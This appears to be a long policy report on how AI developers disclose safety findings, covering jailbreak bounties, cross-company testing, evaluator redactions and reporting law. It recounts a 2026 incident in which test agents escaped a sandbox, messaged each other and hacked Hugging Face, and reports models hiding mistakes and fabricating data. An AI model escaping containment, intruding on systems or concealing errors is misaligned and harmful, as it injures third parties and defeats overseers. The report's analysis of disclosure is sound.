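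Misalignment findings are good candidates for sharing because the harm they describe doesn't need an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe note in an appendix that when the danger is a defect in the technology, people can repair the technology itself instead of everything around it. The hidden-mistakes fault is such a defect. If it were published, three laboratories would know to examine their own training, and criminals would learn very little.

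Shevlane and Dafoe argue that each researcher deciding whether to publish should ask what decision the whole field should make. They reject the common defense that someone else will soon publish the same thing, since every group could say this about every other.

### Two policies of withholding

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the policy, explains that this staged release was meant to leave time between versions to study the risks and benefits.

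OpenAI called holding back GPT-2 an experiment in responsible disclosure. In computer security, where the term comes from, the delay gives a vendor time to write a patch, but here there was no vendor to write one. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that holding the model back was futile. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release his version in defiance of OpenAI. He decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, which is roughly how sharing reasons is supposed to counter the unilateralist's curse.

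When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had learned some useful things in the nine months before. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next smaller model, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full one. Outside researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI published the detector knowing that this would also help people evade it.

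None of this shows whether the delay prevented any harm. The model may have been harmless, or the people most likely to misuse it may not have had it yet. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice for situations where the stakes would be higher.

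The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of aligning advanced AI, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them (MIRI, 2018). MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that this policy covered its research overall.

One of MIRI's main reasons for keeping research private was that alignment work might also advance AI capabilities. It illustrated the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, which makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up. Alignment research of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Alignment research might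 resemble either, and MIRI thought it could take years to find out which. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private because they no longer shied away from ideas that might prove dangerous.

MIRI added that spillover matters less if AGI is close, since a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. A laboratory that expects AGI within a year therefore has less reason to withhold basic theory because of spillover. The argument does not apply to a technique that rivals could use in their next training run.

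In December 2020 MIRI's leaders said the research programme behind the policy had largely failed, and that they no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Because most of the results stayed private, outsiders cannot tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading, or whether critics would have found the programme's problems sooner if the results had been published.

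### What secrecy can hide

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy stole its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this tradition to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They grant that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder. But when hiding is the main protection, the flaws remain, fewer people look for them, and the owners feel safer than they are.

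Their example is anonymisation, the removal of names and other identifying details from personal data. Organisations once published "anonymised" census records and Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could trace them to individuals. Some researchers doubted this, but the practice changed only after others publicly identified people in such data. A private warning might not have had the same effect. An AI company that believes its safeguard works may likewise need to see someone defeat it.

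Secrecy also prevents replication, which safety research already lacks, because outsiders can't check a result that a company keeps to itself. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and only one person assessed it. All ten papers were public, so publishing a result allows outsiders to check it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

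Secrecy can also protect reputations. Bostrom, who has written about dangerous knowledge, also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that insiders gain status from knowing what others do not. When a company withholds a finding about its own model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting the public or itself. Hall and colleagues report that AI developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings.

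Hall and colleagues do not conclude that everyone should publish everything at once. Most security researchers favour coordinated disclosure. Hall and colleagues also point to a problem that they think has no good parallel in security. Publishing the measure a developer uses to judge an AI system can make the measure less useful, because people start trying to score well on it. For example, a safety test can lose its value if developers train their models to pass it.

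### The disclosure ladder

If both secrecy and openness can do harm, researchers need options in between. Navaie proposes four levels of openness as part of a wider code for alignment research. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the cases above.

| Level | What the researchers release | A finding it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation process, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | The hidden-mistakes fault |
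| L1: public with redactions | Public material without the sensitive prompts, weights or attack details, and a logged reason for the cuts | A jailbreak after the fix |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | A method of drawing out a dangerous skill |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the finding and the reason for the delay now, and the material once the risk falls or a remedy exists | A jailbreak before the fix |

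L2 limits who sees the material and L3 limits when they see it, so researchers could combine them. The idea is to separate the evidence for a claim from information that would give a reader new abilities. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug.

The separation works less well for a safety technique that also increases capabilities. Vetted outsiders could confirm that the technique works, but rivals would need the technique itself to make their own models safer, and they would then get the extra capability too.

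Navaie gives the choice of level to a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. They must record who could misuse the material and how, the likelihood and severity of the harm, what could reduce it, which level they chose, and when they will reconsider. A public log names the members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone may appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

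This is much better than a private decision by the company's lawyers, but the lead researcher still helps to judge their own work. In a company, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, although more serious claims still require a named external reviewer. Adoption is voluntary, and Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory that adopts the code alone takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. He tested whether people could score published papers against the code, but nobody has yet tested whether such committees make good decisions.

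The scheme also suits research papers better than emergencies. It sets no deadline for the committee's first decision, and there may not be time to find an outside expert when a jailbreak is already in use. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the other developers whose models have the same fault. At L2 the material goes to people who will try to replicate or break the result, and they may not work for any of the affected companies.

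The public log can itself do harm, because an entry that announces an unfixed jailbreak in a particular model draws attention to it. The committee may therefore have to keep the entry vague, which makes its decision harder to challenge. If two laboratories hold the same finding, each can convene its own committee, and the more permissive committee then decides how much everybody learns.

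## What do AI developers tell one another now?

The largest American AI developers already have a private channel for some of their safety findings. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members may share. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning people who try to break into or manipulate models, and the methods they use. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as help with making biological weapons, skill at attacking computer networks, or a model's ability to operate without human direction.

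Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The Forum calls the scope narrow and says its purpose is to manage major risks to national security and public safety. It spent about a year working out the scope and the "necessary legal protections" with its members' experts and lawyers. The announcement does not explain what those protections are, or what a company may do with a rival's information. If laboratory A sends laboratory B prompts that defeat A's safeguards, B can use them to improve its own filter. A's lawyers will also want to know whether B may show the prompts to customers as evidence that A's model is unsafe.

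The hidden-mistakes fault might count as a weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality", but the Forum's examples of weaknesses are all ways of attacking a model. A could probably send the warning through the Forum, but only the other members would receive it, so it would not reach a Chinese developer using the same training step.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the agreed kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. The update's only sentence on the law says that the system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust rules. The Forum planned to try sharing information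 with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

The update contains no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many findings members sent, how many of the six sent any, how quickly the findings arrived or whether anyone changed a model as a result. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave called for public information on how much members use the channel, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. Their request seems easy to meet, since a yearly count of warnings and the usual time to a fix would reveal little to attackers or competitors.

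In April 2026 Forum members also exchanged information about rivals who copy their models' outputs. A developer can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The companies have a commercial reason to stop this. In the repeated game, each member gains a lot by learning to recognise the copying and loses almost nothing by explaining it to others. Their cooperation here is therefore weak evidence that they would warn one another about a fault in their own training.

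### Testing each other's models

A company can also learn about a rival's model by testing it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to the public. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that these safeguards would not block the tests.

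OpenAI compared the Claude models with its own:

| What OpenAI tested | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Best overall | o3 slightly behind, the others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Avoiding invented facts | Declined to answer up to 70% of the time; often wrong when they did answer | o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more |
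| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | Sonnet 4 among the best; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first | o3 among the best; o4-mini weak |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned in Anthropic's half of the exercise. The o3 model behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

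These scores don't rank the companies. OpenAI knew its own models better and warned against sweeping conclusions. For example, its staff had found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking particular models, then reused them on others. OpenAI expected Claude to do well because the prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Someone who had spent the same time attacking Claude might have found more weaknesses in it.

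The exercise was more useful for exposing gaps in each company's testing. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in situations that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as those where a model might act as a whistleblower. The exercise also revealed errors in the tests. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two performed about equally once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

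A tester could discover this way that a rival's model hides its mistakes, but not which training step was responsible, because the tester sees only how the model behaves. The results can also arrive late. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time it published, so some of the reported weaknesses were in models it was already replacing.

The relationship was also fragile. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of the Techzine story, adds that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a formal agreement to test each other's AI. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), a second-hand account on an investment site, says that the deal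 collapsed at the contract stage and that the reasons are unknown.

Ehsan suggests two possible reasons. First, a tester learns where a rival's safeguards fail and collects answers that it could use for distillation. Second, if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning can become evidence in court. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar, thought the liability in that case "would be enormous". He meant this as an argument for cross-testing, because a company would hesitate to ignore a warning, but the company's lawyers could also see the liability as a reason not to sign.

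### What outside evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators don't sell a competing model, so they avoid some of these problems and can see more than a rival could. However, the developer usually controls part of what they publish.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and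 ask for publication to be delayed.

The Anthropic arrangement soon led to a difficult decision about what to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

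Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this protected the public or Anthropic's lead, because a way of speeding up AI research is both a development hazard, in Bostrom's sense, and a valuable trade secret.

Two safeguards allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR disclosed both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also state its main conclusions about risk freely. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning, and other developers can't use the redacted evidence to look for the same trend in their own work.

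Evaluators have used their freedom to disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

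Access mattered in that second review because the public and private versions of the risk report differed in tone, and only the private one showed how close AI had come to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version, released in August, put the speed-up at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

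None of this amounts to a right to warn other developers. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could be the first to notice that the two share a fault. Permission to publish a redacted report about one company does not by itself allow METR's staff to warn the other privately. A clause allowing urgent private warnings would be a small addition to these contracts. It would matter most for faults like the hidden-mistakes fault, where the recipient needs technical detail that a public report might leave out.

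### An outsider who finds a serious flaw

Most researchers lack such access. They test public models, often without permission, and must then find someone at the company who will listen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave looked at what happens to a researcher who finds a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request.

They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties, which pay people for finding jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Some bounties are open for only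 a month or two and target a particular product or type of attack.

A published jailbreak could help someone cause a disaster before the company has fixed it. This is the usual defense of these agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it, but it justifies a temporary embargo rather than permanent silence. It also doesn't explain why the rules are unclear about telling other developers. A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models may break an agreement with one of them by warning the other three, which can't protect their users unless they know.

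Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report them inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down or fill in a legal complaint, but they couldn't explain the jailbreak method and had no assurance that anyone would act. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defenses can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

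SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply and had no way to find out whether anyone had fixed the flaw. One unanswered email doesn't prove that the company ignores such reports.

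Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers and gets more attention from them, but companies still dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not promise to act. Developers usually rate the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by private criteria, so two companies could rate the same jailbreak very differently. They also have a reason to understate the severity, because they may want to advertise how well their models resist attack.

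Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to ignore reports, though they have no evidence that it did so at any particular company.

Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement, though reports are unpaid. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and they may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the program after the US government, reportedly alarmed by the model's cyber skills, had access to the model suspended within days of its launch. The company also worked with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared scale for grading cyber jailbreaks.

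Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and closed about weapons ones. Another explanation is that the findings differ. Proof that a biological jailbreak works may contain dangerous instructions, and no software patch protects people against a pathogen. That is a reason to keep the model's answers secret, but the researcher can still say that a flaw existed, how bad it was and how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this distinction. Their nondisclosure agreement would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and would always let them tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to handle the reports.

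### A standards body of their own

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body's purpose was AI safety and that its launch was planned for the end of the year or early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

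The proposed standards authority is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide which outside auditors are qualified. FINRA operates under a government regulator, and the companies first wanted federal oversight for their body too. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and the companies continued without federal oversight.

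Common rules for reporting incidents could force a member to report an event whether or not it wants to, which the Forum's agreement does not do. Whether they would depends on enforcement, and the companies have not said what the body could do to a member that stays silent. It is also unclear who would receive the reports. If members had to tell only the authority, the rules would help rivals only if the authority passed the warnings on.

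*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 (Li Jia) of a report in The Information, describes further disagreements about the AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some in the industry feared that the founders would write rules that kept competitors out. The planners had also considered METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not necessarily approached her. Her expertise would be valuable, but her appointment would give METR a role in a body founded by companies that it evaluates.

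By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported that the authority had opened. The companies' target still allowed for a launch in the new year.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

Competitors who meet to agree on standards also risk breaking competition law. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as fixing prices or jointly holding back a product. Telling a rival about a dangerous fault is not such an agreement, but the conversation can come close to one if it moves on to when each company will release its next model. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer to avoid such conversations entirely.

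In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly supported him. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The claim is about a slowdown, so a court could accept it without finding anything wrong with safety warnings. Still, lawyers who see public statements quoted in a lawsuit will probably be more careful about private messages.

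Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, agreed with Altman in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), citing airlines as competitors that already help one another with safety. The Forum's exchange supports Altman's view on technical warnings, which its members had been sharing for well over a year without a waiver. The exchange is much less help to companies that want to agree on a pause, because the Forum's agreement covers only information.

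Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower remedy. Claims Journal also reported that their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A warning about the hidden-mistakes fault might qualify as information about loss of control, though a company would want to be sure before relying on the bill. Someone familiar with the bill said it had become part of the annual defense bill, but in mid-September Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. Antitrust regulators were already signalling doubts about an exemption, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

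The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts this question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would not change the law, but it could remove much of the uncertainty that keeps a cautious company quiet. For instance, regulators could tell A's lawyers that A may describe the faulty training step to its three rivals and send them a test for it, as long as the four companies do not also agree on when each will release its next model.

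## How were the AI incidents of 2026 disclosed, and what did the law require?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well these agents could hack, so it had switched off some of their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, but they broke in while looking for answers to the test.

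### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates come from Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or was told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanges messages with other agents and reaches the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads back to a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
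| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI opens a security incident | OpenAI's security leaders, who do not grasp what the agents' messages mean |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice, without knowing whose agents they were | The public; Hugging Face has also told law enforcement |
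| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | A third alert; OpenAI starts stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | The public |
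| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. Almost all of the delay before 21 July was therefore in detecting the problem, so a stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened it, though better monitoring might have. OpenAI had software that reads its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

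Detection was delayed partly because information was slow to spread inside OpenAI. The team that saw the odd behaviour in late May had the most important warning sign, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or why it mattered. OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the longer technical report says only that they "could have".

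OpenAI reported an ordinary software flaw much faster. It opened the security incident on 5 July and privately reported the flaw to the product's supplier on 6 July. Security teams have a routine for reporting such flaws, but OpenAI admits that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. It has since written clearer rules about who must be told of such behaviour and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

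The two companies found the link in a single exchange by comparing evidence. OpenAI had discovered Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had left behind, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days before this exchange, but only as a worried customer.

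### Five weeks of partial answers

After 21 July, the delay was in sharing the details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were publicly asking OpenAI for more information. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Any details shared through the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange were not reaching these executives, whose companies may not have been members.

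Hugging Face published its report first, on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23-page report with the short update OpenAI issued the next day. OpenAI presented more details at a security conference on 5 August and published its own 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

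Some of this wait was reasonable, because OpenAI had to reconstruct what a large number of agents had done, and a hasty account could have misled people or described flaws that suppliers had not yet fixed. But OpenAI could have told other developers in July that agents under test were leaving one another messages, without explaining how the agents had got out. This warning sign was probably the most useful thing for other laboratories to look for, and they had reason to look. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems in pre-release testing.

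METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore left out the sighting in May, the alert in June and the security incident of 5 July, which best explain why nobody acted sooner. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

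### Where Reuters and OpenAI disagree

Reuters published an account in July, before OpenAI's report, and CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays the main findings. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Both can be true, because the earlier contact was a customer's enquiry and OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists that enquiry under 16 July, based on OpenAI's conference talk.

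The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Two of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's notice. Each version has some support, because OpenAI later said that an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face's incident when the two companies spoke on 20 July.

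Reports differ on when OpenAI realised its agent was responsible for the hack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* summarises Reuters as saying that this happened on 16 July. If so, OpenAI kept quiet for four days while Hugging Face and the police looked for the attacker. The fuller version in CTech doesn't support this, since it says OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were.

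### More incidents, and who found them

OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. It had found four accounts on four other services that the agents used during the incident, plus a few from other tests, and was notifying the services' owners.

Outside researchers then began finding more. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face as early as 13 May and used them to probe its servers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing led to a breach or was part of the July attack. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the 13 May event. The researchers answered that the report covered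 the theft of one user's credential but not the probing.

Other researchers linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their AI's role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. OpenAI therefore could not have reported that incident earlier. In the wiki case, by contrast, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the activity and promised a framework for reporting events that reveal something about a model's behaviour but don't look like security incidents.

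On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that the cases included models hiding mistakes and making up data. This behaviour is very close to the hidden-mistakes example, and here the developer did publish it. OpenAI set itself voluntary deadlines of six and twelve business days (at least eight and sixteen calendar days) for future disclosures, but no authority can penalise it for missing them.

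Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may turn out to be trivial, but the figure supports the Forum's worry that a broad duty to report could overwhelm a regulator with reports. It also suggests that the published cases are far from a complete list.

### What the law required

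Two reporting laws were in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and a third had passed but not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. OpenAI has signed the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how a company can comply. New York's RAISE Act was amended to bring it close to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

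| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |
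| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
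| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The break-in does not fit California's list well. Nobody stole the model's weights and nobody was hurt. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The known damage was far smaller. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

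The rule on deception comes closest. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not escape from OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for tests may not apply. But getting past a control isn't necessarily deceiving the people who set it, and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially risen is debatable. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

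The case for a duty to report is stronger in the EU. The Code names serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and an incident in which agents had administrator-level access to another company's production systems may well qualify. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident lists kinds of harm, and a cyberattack is not one of them. A company could argue that a breach that did little lasting damage falls outside the definition.

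Whether the Act requires a report also depends on which model was involved. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. Their involvement gives the AI Office a stronger claim to a report, though perhaps only on their smaller part of the incident. California's law does cover models that a company uses only internally, but an incident must involve injuries or a catastrophe before the company has to report it.

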